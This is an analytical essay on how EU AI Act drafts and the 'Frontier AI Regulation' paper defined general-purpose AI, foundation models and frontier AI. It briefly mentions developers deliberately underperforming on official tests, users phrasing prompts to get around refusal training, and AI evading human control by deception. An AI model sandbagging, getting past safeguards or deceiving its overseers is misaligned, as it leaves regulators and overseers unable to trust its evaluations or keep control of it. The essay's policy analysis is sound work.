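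O*NET divides work so finely that, as Uuk and colleagues point out, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate tasks. It also lists tasks by occupation, so an image classifier that spots defects might get separate credit for inspecting timber, castings, fabrics and food, and reach ten tasks that way. The same classifier would score close to zero on BIG-bench, because its tasks are for language models. The AI Index, an annual Stanford University report that Uuk and colleagues also consider, divides AI into seven broad areas, so no system could reach ten there without counting the subdivisions.

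An official EU list would avoid some of this, since its drafters could merge duplicates and keep tasks at a similar level of detail. They would also need staff to add new tasks as products changed. But someone would still have to decide how finely to divide the work, and companies near the threshold would lobby over that decision. Uuk and colleagues also worry that providers would game the threshold. If ten tasks triggered the duties, a provider could disable one and sell a system that did nine.

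### Performance, adaptability and emergence

Counting tasks also leaves open how well a system must do them. Uuk and colleagues point out that a basic autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, but very badly. Their performance test therefore requires a system to do tasks meaningfully well, as measured by benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems used to compare systems.

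An authority would have to choose the benchmarks, the measures and a pass mark. Many published benchmarks go unused, and some measure their target in misleading ways. A single score can also leave out a lot. HELM, a Stanford project for evaluating language models, uses several measures for each task because a useful system needs to be more than accurate. A fixed pass mark would also include more small models as they improve. Llama 3.2 1B, a 2024 model small enough for a phone, scored about 49% on MMLU, the test of knowledge, against about 44% for GPT-3. Any MMLU pass mark that includes GPT-3 therefore includes Llama 3.2 1B too.

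Uuk and colleagues warn that providers might deliberately do badly on an official test. Providers have some commercial reason not to, because a company that advertises high scores to customers would struggle to explain low ones to a regulator. Commission researchers have still favoured testing. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues concluded that standardised evaluation of general capabilities was the most appropriate basis for defining foundation models. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) published a more detailed scheme, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, which proposes measuring models in four cognitive domains, including comprehension and logical reasoning, and combining the results into a single measure of generality. The scheme is close to the test suite Moës wanted and avoids counting tasks, but the EU would still have to choose a value for x.

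The adaptability test measures how easily a system learns something new. An authority could test the system on an unfamiliar task after giving it no examples (zero-shot learning) or only a few (few-shot learning). A large language model often succeeds, while a facial recognition program fails because it is useless without a picture of a face. Of the four tests, this is the closest to the definition by Gutierrez and colleagues, and it would cover AI Dungeon, which the Council's wording did not.

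The difficulty is deciding how much help a system may have in adapting to a new task. Uuk and colleagues count both prompting and fine-tuning as adaptation. But with enough new data and computing power, fine-tuning comes close to training a new system, and by that standard even an image classifier is adaptable. A workable test would have to limit the help, for instance to five examples and no change to the parameters, but Uuk and colleagues don't propose a limit. They do concede that some systems without a fixed purpose cannot learn in this way, and that future ones may do new tasks with hardly any adaptation.

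The last test is emergence, the appearance of new abilities as developers make a model bigger or train it for longer. An authority could compare versions of one model, say with 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, or with 10^20 and 10^24 FLOP of training compute, and look for tasks that only the version with more parameters or compute can do. Uuk and colleagues think emergence is a sign of generality because nobody can limit a system to a fixed set of tasks beforehand if its abilities appear unplanned.

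They also admit that the test is "not an ideal determinant". Most of the evidence came from language models, and the absence of a jump in ability proves little, because an ability may go unnoticed until somebody types the right prompt. The test would also be expensive because it requires training models in a full range of sizes, which few companies do just to see what changes.

A jump can also come from the way researchers mark the answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued in 2023. Suppose an answer is ten words long and earns a point only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right 60% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). At 80% per word the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. The model has improved steadily, but a graph of its scores looks as if an ability had suddenly appeared. An authority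 that used this test could change a system's legal status by changing the marking scheme.

Uuk and colleagues recommend that the EU set a threshold for each of the four tests and count a system as general-purpose if it passes any one of them. This makes the definition harder to game, since a provider's system would have to fail all four tests to avoid it. But if even one test is too loose, for example because the task list divides tasks too finely or the limit on fine-tuning is too generous, the definition will include narrow systems, which the paper explicitly aimed to exclude.

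### Keeping the term wide, or doing without it

Some policy writers did not want the definition to exclude narrow systems. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, published *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, a brief with researchers from other organisations and more than 50 signatories. The brief calls general-purpose AI "an expansive category" and says the law should cover a spectrum of technologies beyond chatbots and large language models. It recommends the Council's definition as a model. Gahntz, one of the lead authors, had proposed the Mozilla definition the year before.

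The brief mainly warns that developers would escape their duties. It argues that harms start with choices about data and design, which companies further down the chain cannot undo, and that a standard legal disclaimer should not shift responsibility to those companies. If the main worry is that developers will be exempted, a definition that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow. The brief is less helpful on the start-ups that a wide definition would also cover. It describes the developers in question as "often well-resourced large companies", but 45% of the start-ups in the appliedAI survey said they were selling general-purpose AI.

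The AI Now Institute also warned against writing narrow evaluation methods into law, because scrutiny could become a box-ticking exercise. The warning was about how to scrutinise general-purpose AI systems, but it applies equally to a test suite that decides which systems the rules cover.

ALLAI, a Dutch campaign group for responsible AI, wanted to avoid defining general-purpose AI altogether. Muller (2023), in *General Purpose AI*, called it "virtually impossible" to define such systems in a legally sound way without creating loopholes. Like other critics, she objected to "pattern detection" in the Council's list of examples. She proposed asking instead whether a high-risk use was reasonably foreseeable. If so, the system would be high-risk, whether or not anyone called it general-purpose.

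Muller went through the high-risk requirements one by one and found few that company A could not meet, contrary to the usual objection that A would need to know what company B will build. For example, only A can build in the ability to keep logs, and most technical means of human oversight also have to be part of the original design. A can check that its data are relevant and representative in general, and for foreseeable uses it can also consider the people the system will affect. The clearest exception was a rule that two people must confirm certain biometric identifications, which only the user can follow.

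This handles the problem of intended purpose better than most of the definitions do, but Muller considered only which company was better placed to meet each requirement, and explicitly did not consider whether any company could meet it. The draft Act required training data to be complete and free of errors, which no company could guarantee for hundreds of billions of words from the internet. Muller also accepted that general-purpose systems might always have to meet the high-risk requirements, even when people used them only for harmless things, and argued that this would improve their quality. The image classifier would probably have to meet them too, since medical use is easy to foresee.

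### What each group wanted from the term

These groups had no products to protect, but their definitions mostly suit the policies they promoted. The Future of Life Institute wanted heavy duties for providers. Brakel and Uuk asked for an outside body to inspect providers' documents and quality controls, whereas the Council would have let providers do these checks themselves. They also wanted providers to find out who their customers were, what those customers planned to build and whether they kept to those plans. They argued that this would not burden large providers much, and called the companies concerned the largest and best-resourced in the world.

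That case is much weaker if a twelve-person firm with an image classifier has the same duties, so the institute had a good reason to remove single-purpose products from the definition. It also wanted the definition to leave room for future systems that could act on their own or plan over long periods, and urged lawmakers to keep the term "sufficiently broad". A small language model can also do distinct tasks, so the word "distinct" did not reconcile the two aims by "capturing only the most disruptive systems", as Brakel and Uuk thought it did. The institute's own list included BERT, so the definition would have applied to universities and hobbyists as well as the companies described in the position paper.

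The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published in September 2023, proposed separate duties for three tiers. The lightest would apply to the more than 400 providers of generative AI systems, products that create text or images. The other two tiers covered general-purpose models, with about 14 providers in Type I and about 10 in Type II, the cutting edge. Six companies were in both groups, so the duties for models would have fallen on about 18 companies in all, and the full set on only about 10, which would make strict rules easier to defend.

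Its blueprint separated the tiers by generality, which the organisation considered a fairly good predictor of risk. Moës had asked for a test suite eighteen months earlier, but his organisation now suggested measuring generality by training compute, which companies already knew from their own bills, until better measures became available.

The Future Society also found that most definitions conflated general-purpose AI, foundation models and generative AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) had done so on 31 March, using "general purpose AI" and "foundation models" as two names for the same thing and describing them as a new wave of AGI technologies. In a brief published the same day, Muller told readers not to confuse general-purpose AI with AGI, which did not exist. Terminology in the wider literature was also inconsistent. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced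 AI governance* collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI.

Most of this remains unsettled. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) still finds definitions of "AI model" sparse and fragmented. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026), which includes the EU, found that three-quarters of the binding instruments with relevant rules did not define general-purpose AI. Most definitions were in guidance and strategy papers, where a loose definition does less harm.

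By July 2023 Parliament wanted separate rules for foundation models, but the Future of Life Institute opposed separating them from other general-purpose AI. Brakel and Uuk argued that if a provider faced extra duties because other companies could build on its model, it might stop letting them, and small European firms would lose access. They gave Claude as an example of a general-purpose system that was not a foundation model, saying that Anthropic offered it only as a finished product. The example was poor, since companies such as Notion were already building on Claude. But the mistake somewhat supports their argument, because a classification based on how a company sells its model can change when the company signs a new contract.

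## Parliament's two definitions, 2023

The Council had finished its text when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the European Parliament was still working on its own. Over the next six months, Parliament wrote two definitions, one for AI systems and one for the models inside them, and gave most of the new duties to the companies that provide the models.

ChatGPT changed the product that legislators had in mind. The Council had mostly been thinking about components, such as the face recogniser inside a border-control system, but anyone could open ChatGPT in a browser, including politicians. *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported that two German members had given ChatGPT-drafted speeches in Parliament to show that AI needed reining in. Before ChatGPT, lawmakers had not been sure how to include such systems in the Act, or whether they needed to,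 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe's first AI rules*. "Then ChatGPT kind of boom, exploded," said Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who led Parliament's work on the Act with Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat.

Tudorache had argued for covering the new models before ChatGPT came out, according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*, and national governments had been debating them since 2021. But in May 2023 he said in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* that "the reality has changed since the fall", when the Council had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. That description is fair, since the Council's text defined general-purpose systems but put off deciding what their providers had to do. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* warned of the opposite danger, that politicians would rewrite AI laws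 after every much-hyped advance.

### How one definition became two

On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Tudorache and Benifei presented a definition of general-purpose AI. According to *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* (Meyer, 2023), the definition covered any AI system "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Providers would have to let outsiders audit a system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how well people can understand why it produces a given output).

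In April, 12 members of Parliament published an open letter asking for rules on AI tools beyond the high-risk list (SiliconANGLE, *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI*, 2023). Three days later, the news site Euractiv described a compromise text that separated foundation models from general-purpose AI. The text used the March wording, almost unchanged, to define "foundation model" and gave "general-purpose AI" a new definition. Parliament's committees agreed on the text on 11 May. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the vote.

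Parliament probably moved the wording because it had decided to regulate models. "Trained on broad data at scale" describes how a developer makes a model, and fits a finished product less well. In the official version of Parliament's text, the definition of a foundation model begins with the odd phrase "an AI system model", which looks like a leftover from the edit.

### What a system can do

Parliament's Article 3(1d) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that people can use in and adapt to many different applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". This definition starts with what the system can do, whereas the Council's started with the provider's intention to offer "generally applicable functions".

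AI Dungeon, the game built on GPT-3, fell outside the Council's definition because its makers intended it only as a game. Parliament's definition would include it because of the unplanned uses that players found. A provider could no longer avoid the term by describing its product narrowly, but an authority would have to find out what the product could do, which takes more work than reading the provider's description.

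Parliament also dropped the Council's list of examples. The list included "pattern detection", which was the main reason spam filters and statistics programs could count as general-purpose. Without the list, they would have to be useful in a wide range of applications they weren't designed for, which rules out spam filters.

The last clause has no counterpart in the Council's text. It closely resembles the Future of Life Institute's proposal, which referred to tasks for which a system "was not intentionally and specifically trained". The clause excludes most narrow tools, because they do only what their makers planned. It also makes the definition depend on the developer's intention again, since nobody can tell which uses a system was not designed for without knowing what it was designed for. Without the word "specifically", the clause could exclude GPT-3, because OpenAI meant it to be useful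 for text of all kinds. But OpenAI did not design it specifically for translating menus or drafting wedding speeches, so those uses satisfy the clause.

Parliament made the institute's definition stricter in one respect and arguably looser in another. The institute's definition required only some of the tasks to be unplanned, whereas Parliament's requires a wide range of unplanned applications. But Parliament also replaced "tasks" with "applications". Gutierrez and colleagues, who wrote the institute's definition, had treated "application" as another name for a sector of the economy, and an image classifier can serve many sectors. If a firm designs a classifier for sorting fruit and its customers retrain it to find cracks in bridges and tumours in scans, those are arguably three applications, and the firm designed it for only one of them.

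Fernandez Llorca and colleagues compared the texts of the three EU institutions. They read the definition as excluding narrow systems and referring to the highly capable ones that the public had come to know through ChatGPT. They are probably right about what Parliament meant, but the wording does not clearly exclude narrow systems. Nor does it require high capability, since a system can be usable in many applications and mediocre in each.

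### What a foundation model is

Article 3(1c) sets three conditions for a foundation model. Its developer must have used broad training data "at scale" and aimed for "generality of output", and people must be able to adapt the model to many "distinctive" tasks. The conditions about data and adaptation come from the Stanford group that introduced the term in 2021. Parliament added the condition about output, which depends partly on the developer's aims.

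Parliament set no figure for "at scale". It also defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources "above a very high threshold", without giving a figure. None of the duties in Article 28b depends on the definition of large training runs.

Recital 60e was looser than most technical descriptions of foundation models. *AI Foundation Models* (2023), an explainer from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, noted that these models generally learn from data that nobody has labelled by hand. The recital, by contrast, allowed any training method, and it covered models that handle one kind of data or several.

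Recital 60g excludes models that are built for a limited set of applications and cannot be adapted to a wide range of tasks, such as "simple multi-purpose AI systems". The stated reason is that they are easier to interpret and therefore less unpredictable. This reason is weak, because a neural network that only analyses X-rays can be as opaque as one that generates text. But the X-ray network is easier to test because it has far fewer kinds of output to check, and that would have justified the exclusion just as well.

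Under Parliament's definitions, GPT-3.5 is a foundation model, and ChatGPT, the product OpenAI built on it, is a general-purpose AI system. A CV-screening tool built on the same model is not a general-purpose AI system, because it has a specific purpose.

### Why the duties moved to the model

Parliament's explanation in recital 60g begins with the weak position of companies further down the chain. Company B, which builds the CV-screening tool, has no control over how company A develops the underlying model and little power to make A cooperate. Parliament also mentioned the models' complexity and unexpected effects. It did not want to treat the models as high-risk AI, so it wrote a separate list of duties in Article 28b.

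Before releasing a foundation model, its provider would have to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove. It would have to examine its data sources for suitability and bias. The model would need appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, cybersecurity and "corrigibility", which roughly means people can correct it when it goes wrong. The provider would also have to limit energy use once standards for this existed, set up a quality management system, register the model in an EU database, and write documentation good enough for companies like B to meet their own obligations. It would have to keep that documentation available for ten years.

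Providers of models used in generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images, audio or video, had three further duties. They had to tell people that they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against producing illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the model's training data. These duties also applied to a company that specialised someone else's foundation model into a generative system.

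Most of Article 28b avoids the problem of intended purpose, because it applies to the model whatever anyone builds with it. The Council had stretched the high-risk requirements to fit general-purpose systems by treating every possible high-risk use as an intended one. Article 28b's data requirement is also more realistic than the one in the Commission's draft, because it requires appropriate measures to examine the data rather than data free of errors.

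In other respects Article 28b was stricter than the Council's rules. It covered open-source models, had no exemption for small companies, and applied even if a provider's instructions forbade high-risk uses. However, Parliament softened the outside audits in the March proposal. It now listed involving independent experts as an example of a suitable method, and acknowledged in recital 60h that the expertise for formal assessments was lacking.

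By contrast, the term "general-purpose AI system" had little legal effect in the text and was used mainly in Article 28. If B modified such a system so that it became high-risk, B would become the legal provider of the modified system, and the original provider would have to hand over documentation and give technical help. The same duty to help applied to the provider of a foundation model that B built directly into a high-risk system.

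There is a reasonable case against regulating the model so heavily. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that risk "kind of depends where you apply the technology", and contrasted medical and legal uses with accounting and advertising. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that answer, but Fernandez Llorca and colleagues, who had no product to sell, made a related argument. The provider of the finished system knows how it will be used and can add suitable protections, while a company that distributes its model as a software library may have no way to see what others do with it, or whether it has caused an accident. They concluded that model providers' duties should fit what those providers can do, and that providers need to be open with companies further down the chain.

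This supports the documentation duty more clearly than the duty to foresee risks to democracy. But A can find and fix some problems, such as bias from the training data, much more easily than B can, and Parliament was right to make A responsible for those.

### The five test systems

The table compares Parliament's two definitions with the Council's. For GPT-3 and the leading model of late 2026, the first two columns refer to a product built on the model, such as a chatbot.

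| Test system | Council: general-purpose AI system | Parliament: general-purpose AI system | Parliament: foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier sold to many industries | Yes | Probably not, though "applications" leaves room for doubt | Probably not |
| Chemistry model that predicts toxicity | Probably not | No | No |
| One-billion-parameter language model | Yes, if sold for several uses | Yes | Depends on "at scale" |
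| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leading model of late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Parliament's definitions mainly change the result for the image classifier. It easily fits the Council's definition, but its maker designed it to label pictures, which is hardly "generality of output". A larger vision model that others adapt to many tasks might qualify as a foundation model, even if some of them use it only to classify images.

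Neither of Parliament's definitions covers the chemistry model. Someone could use it to look for poisons, but that would be only one unplanned use, not a wide range of them.

The small language model qualifies as a general-purpose AI system, because Parliament set no standard of quality. Whether it is also a foundation model depends on what "scale" measures. TinyLlama, for instance, has far fewer parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on far more text. If scale means the amount of training data, a small firm that offered such a model would have the same duties as OpenAI.

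Parliament's extra duties for generative AI, set out in Article 28b, cover only programs that contain a foundation model. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues point out that not every program that generates content contains one. Developers have made image generators with older methods since at least 2014, usually on a much smaller scale. The extra duties would not apply to a face-generating program of that kind, even if its pictures were convincing.

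### Defining the class by test results

Fernandez Llorca and colleagues also objected to "at scale" because the scale keeps changing. Llama 2 (2023) had roughly 200 times as many parameters as BERT (2019) and 600 times as much training data. The relevant numbers also differ between text, images, audio and video. A fixed threshold in the Act would therefore soon cover too much, while a vague word like "scale" leaves each authority to choose its own threshold. If lawmakers did set a threshold, they would need a quick way to update it.

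They argue that the law should instead define foundation models by their capabilities, and identify those capabilities with standardised benchmarks. Policymakers want a definition because they worry about what the models can do, and the amount of data is only an indirect sign of that. Company B could also consult the benchmark results when judging the risks of its own product.

Defining these models by their abilities fits the purpose of the law better than counting tokens. It would leave out a model with a vast dataset and poor abilities, and include a small one whose developers had found a better way to train it. But it depends on tests that did not yet exist in a form fit for law. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues wrote that researchers were still developing and validating them, and Parliament said much the same about auditing methods in recital 60h. Parliament used benchmarks only to judge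 whether a provider had met its duties, not to decide which providers had duties.

Timing is a further problem that better benchmarks would not solve. A developer can test a model only after at least partly training it, but Article 28b required providers to deal with risks before and throughout development. If the definition relied only on test results, a company could learn that it had these duties too late to fulfil some of them. It could estimate its scores in advance, but the best single predictor would be the planned training compute. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues themselves found that compute was the main factor in predicting how well language models do on the knowledge test MMLU. A workable law would probably have to use a rough number, such as planned compute, to warn companies early, and then use tests to correct the classification.

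### One phrase with two official meanings

By the summer of 2023, "general-purpose AI system" had two official definitions in the same legislative process, neither of which was law. In July the Council of the European Union sent national delegations a note that recorded both. An image classifier counted as general-purpose AI under one definition but probably not under the other.

The term "foundation model" added to the confusion because people used it as though it belonged on the same scale as "general-purpose AI". The Associated Press called foundation models a subcategory of general-purpose AI and treated them as another name for large language models. Neither description fits Parliament's text, in which a foundation model is a component and need not handle language at all. CCIA Europe complained in September that people sometimes assumed "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" meant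 exactly the same thing. Even Parliament's summary put the rules for generative models under the heading "Obligations for general purpose AI". Parliament's definition of a foundation model had also appeared in the March proposal as the definition of general-purpose AI.

None of these meanings singled out the most capable models, so a researcher worried about only a handful of those models could not use "general-purpose AI" in any official sense without including many weaker systems.

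## Why the authors of "Frontier AI Regulation" chose another term, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, three weeks after Parliament's vote, 24 researchers published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on how governments could regulate the most capable AI models. They proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences. They called the models "frontier AI" and said in a footnote that they were deliberately avoiding the term "general-purpose AI".

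### Two reasons in one footnote

In footnote 9 of "Frontier AI Regulation", Anderljung and colleagues write that they "intentionally avoid" the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with its use in the AI Act "and other legislation", which they don't name. They describe frontier AI as "a related but narrower class" of systems with general-purpose functionality and "relatively advanced and novel" capabilities.

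These two reasons are independent. Lawmakers already used the term in their own sense, which created a risk of confusion that a suitable EU definition would have removed. The wish for a narrower class did not depend on whether any law used the term.

The EU had two official definitions of "general-purpose AI" at the time, and the Council's included image classifiers. A Brussels official could therefore have read a proposal to license "general-purpose AI" as a plan to license companies that sell photo-sorting software. Anderljung and colleagues knew the drafts and cited Parliament's text when they introduced foundation models.

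They objected only to the label. The footnote is attached to a sentence about "general-purpose functionality", and elsewhere they write about "general-purpose models like LLMs" (large language models). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023), which shares seven authors with *Frontier AI Regulation*, uses "general-purpose AI systems" in its opening sentence. That paper is mostly about how to test models for dangerous abilities, while *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, is about what governments should require. These researchers seem to have been comfortable with the term until they had to say whom a law should cover.

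The new term still depended partly on EU vocabulary. Anderljung and colleagues based it on "foundation model", a term Parliament had just defined and tied to a long list of duties. This overlap probably did little harm, since they used the Stanford group's definition, which covers much the same models as Parliament's.

Adding an adjective to "general-purpose AI" would also have prevented most of the confusion. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a forum post for people who work on extreme risks from AI, suggests "advanced general-purpose AI", and the British government chose "highly capable general-purpose AI" in October 2023. The EU drafts were therefore a good reason not to use the term without an adjective in 2023, but they did not make a new term necessary. The wish to name a narrower class of AI was a more important reason for choosing one.

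### Breadth is not danger

Anderljung and colleagues do not explain in the footnote why they wanted a narrower class. Two reasons can be inferred from the rest of the paper, although the authors never give them as reasons for avoiding the term.

One reason is that "Frontier AI Regulation" is about severe risks to public safety, and a system's breadth is a poor guide to those. To show how rules could vary with risk, the paper describes four hypothetical systems. The first, a chatbot that answers school-level biology questions, poses no severe risk. The second, an assistant that can read and summarise large amounts of research but has no new ideas, is an uncertain case. The third helps develop vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them, so it has both safe and very dangerous uses. The fourth can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic like COVID and autonomously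 order its manufacture. The paper calls each of the last three a "general-purpose personal assistant", so a test of generality alone could not separate them.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also says that the foundation models on the market in 2023 did not yet appear dangerous enough to threaten public safety. On that view, models like GPT-4 were already general but did not yet have the abilities that the paper was concerned about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a similar complaint about "AGI", quoted in a comment on *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*. He said that the term "emphasizes generality above all else", although GPT-3 was already general and still lacked human-level competence.

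Breadth does matter indirectly. Anderljung and colleagues argue that three problems make frontier models hard to regulate, one of which is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers make it bigger, but skills such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi had appeared suddenly in several models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues reply that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a car crashes. A smoother measure might predict the jump, but nobody knows in advance which measure to use. Users also keep finding new abilities after release. For example, they found that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step.

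Another problem is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the training. The last problem is that models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build it. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on public websites. In March, a Stanford team used it to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600.

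People can also misuse or steal a narrow model. But unexpected abilities are mainly a problem of broad models, because nobody can test a foundation model on every task it might be able to do. Breadth does not measure how dangerous a model is, but it makes danger harder to rule out, which is a good reason to include it in the definition.

### Licences need a small target

The other inferred reason is that the proposed duties are heavy. Anderljung and colleagues discuss voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that can fine companies, and a government licence to release a frontier model, which they compare to the approval a new medicine needs before sale. They also consider requiring a licence to develop a model, because thieves could steal it or the developer could use it internally before release. This also has precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special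 certificate for test flights and most people who keep certain dangerous pathogens have to register with the government.

"Frontier AI Regulation" says that licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and could be too burdensome for the AI systems of 2023. Few companies should therefore need a licence. Many of the start-ups in the appliedAI survey that thought they were selling general-purpose AI could not have afforded an approval process like the one for medicines.

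The Council had less need for a narrow term, at least for its information-sharing rule, because telling a customer where the training data came from is much less burdensome than obtaining a licence. "Frontier AI Regulation" also contains light duties, and it says that risk assessments, outside experts and monitoring after release would suit other foundation models too. A narrower class was necessary mainly for the strictest rules, such as licences and limits on how much more capable each new model may be than the last.

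### The definition, part by part

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI models as foundation models that are highly capable and could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

"Frontier AI Regulation" relies on the Stanford definition of "foundation model", and suggests calling training data broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. A large collection of web pages would count as broad, but weather records would not. A model that only generates music would not count as a foundation model because it has too few uses. The paper concedes that these ideas may be too vague for a law, and suggests that a regulator could instead list types of model, or behaviour such as competently answering questions on many topics.

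"Frontier AI Regulation" never defines "highly capable". In practice, it focuses on models that advance the state of the art, and it suggests identifying them by the amount of compute used in training.

The word "could" is there because many of the proposed duties apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Read loosely, it would exclude almost nothing, since "Frontier AI Regulation" stresses that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. An appendix uses a stricter wording, which requires "good reason to believe" that a model could have dangerous abilities. The paper also says regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models could have them.

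"Frontier AI Regulation" gives four examples of dangerous abilities: helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each person, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. An ability counts as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely, so a model that just repeats weapon-making instructions anyone can easily find would not qualify. A model could also stop being classed as frontier AI if society got better at defending itself.

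Of the five test systems, the image classifier does not count as a frontier model because it does only one job. The language model with one billion parameters is a foundation model (the Stanford group's own examples include BERT, which is smaller), but it is not highly capable. GPT-3 is also a foundation model and led the field in 2020, but it does not qualify because the authors did not think even the better models of 2023 were dangerous enough. A leading model of late 2026 qualifies because it is more than one generation ahead of the models they had in mind.

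"Frontier AI Regulation" excludes a narrow chemistry model from its definition of frontier AI, however dangerous the model is, because it isn't a foundation model. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers had a drug-discovery system look for the most poisonous molecules it could find. The system produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. The paper argues that the developer of such a system intends or at least foresees the harm, so more specific laws can deal with it and courts can more easily hold the developer liable. Where those laws have gaps, the paper calls on governments to close them urgently.

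That argument works well against somebody who trains a model to design poisons. It is weaker against a drug company that publishes a toxicity predictor to keep patients safe, since the company intends no harm and may not have thought about poisoners. A better argument for the exclusion is that a regulator can tell from a toxicity model's purpose that someone might use it to find poisons, without first having to discover any hidden abilities. An ordinary rule on such models would therefore be enough, but somebody still has to write it.

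### Turning the definition into a legal test

Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition is not precise enough for a law, and they devote an appendix to what a better one would need. It should cover everything that needs regulating and nothing else, and be precise, understandable without expert knowledge, easy to apply, and flexible enough to remain usable as the technology advances. The Institute for Law & AI credits this list to Jonas Schuett, one of the 24 authors.

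They add that a developer should be able to find out before training whether the rules will apply. Some duties, such as assessing risks and protecting the model from theft, start that early, so a definition that relies on test results, as the Commission researchers' proposal did, would identify the model too late. The definition therefore has to be based on what the developer plans in advance, namely data, algorithms and compute.

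This is hard to combine with a definition based on danger. The authors write that nobody has a rigorous method for predicting whether a model will have dangerous abilities. An expert regulator could keep a list of such abilities, but the list might grow until it overburdened developers. Lawmakers could limit that growth by naming factors to consider, such as the scale and probability of harm, but the authors expect estimates of these to be very contentious. Even with a list, a company would not know whether the model it plans to train will have those abilities.

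The simplest suggestion in "Frontier AI Regulation" is a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. That was probably more than any developer had used by then, and it would have cost about $100 million or more in computing alone. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times less compute, and TinyLlama about 5,000 times less. The threshold is objective, developers can estimate before training whether a model will cross it, and a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can afford to comply with the rules. The White House used the same figure in a 2023 executive order.

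The threshold loses its meaning as algorithms improve. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for its 2023 AI summit, cites research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. If that continued, matching a 2023 model that took 10^26 FLOP would after t years require only

10^26 ÷ 2^t FLOP.

After three years, an equally capable model would need about 1.3 × 10^25 operations to train, far below the threshold. After ten years, it would need about 10^23, less than GPT-3 used.

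Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by a formula, much as US laws adjust sums of money for inflation. That would keep the threshold at roughly the same level of ability, but it would gradually remove its other advantage, which is that it exempts developers with small budgets. If the threshold fell to 10^23 FLOP, reaching it would cost about $100,000 at 2023 prices. A university department could afford that, and would then need a licence designed for companies like OpenAI. Anderljung and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, writing that if millions of people could afford to build frontier models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and to strengthen defences against misuse.

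The threshold also leaves a loophole, because a company could release a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP and somebody else could continue training it past the threshold. To prevent that, the authors consider minimal rules on releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of that compute. The stricter version would start at 10^24 FLOP, only slightly more than Llama 2 took. A class meant for a handful of companies would quickly become much larger, although the duties at the lower end would be light.

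Another option is to regulate only models expected to do better than those that testing has shown to be safe. If a model has no dangerous abilities, one that will probably do worse on everything shouldn't have any either. This seems better than a fixed number because the threshold would rise whenever testing showed a more capable model to be safe, and stay where it was if the model turned out to be dangerous.

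It is hard to tell in advance which of two models will be more capable. Suppose model A took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and passed every safety test. Model B will need only 3 × 10^25, but its developer has found a more efficient algorithm. If the regulator goes by compute alone, B is exempt, although it could easily turn out more capable than A. To judge properly, the regulator would have to understand the algorithm, which the developer probably wants to keep secret.

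"Frontier AI Regulation" does not choose between these options and calls none of them fully satisfying. It says any definition will probably cover too much, so it favors clear exemptions, for example for every model below 10^26 FLOP. Using the number to exempt models is more modest and easier to defend than treating every model above it as dangerous, though an exemption also becomes too generous as algorithms improve.

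Some of the 24 also preferred a different definition, in which "frontier AI" meant development aimed at new and broad abilities, for instance by using more compute than any deployed model. A regulator could then identify frontier AI without first estimating how dangerous it was.

### A moving frontier or a fixed level of danger

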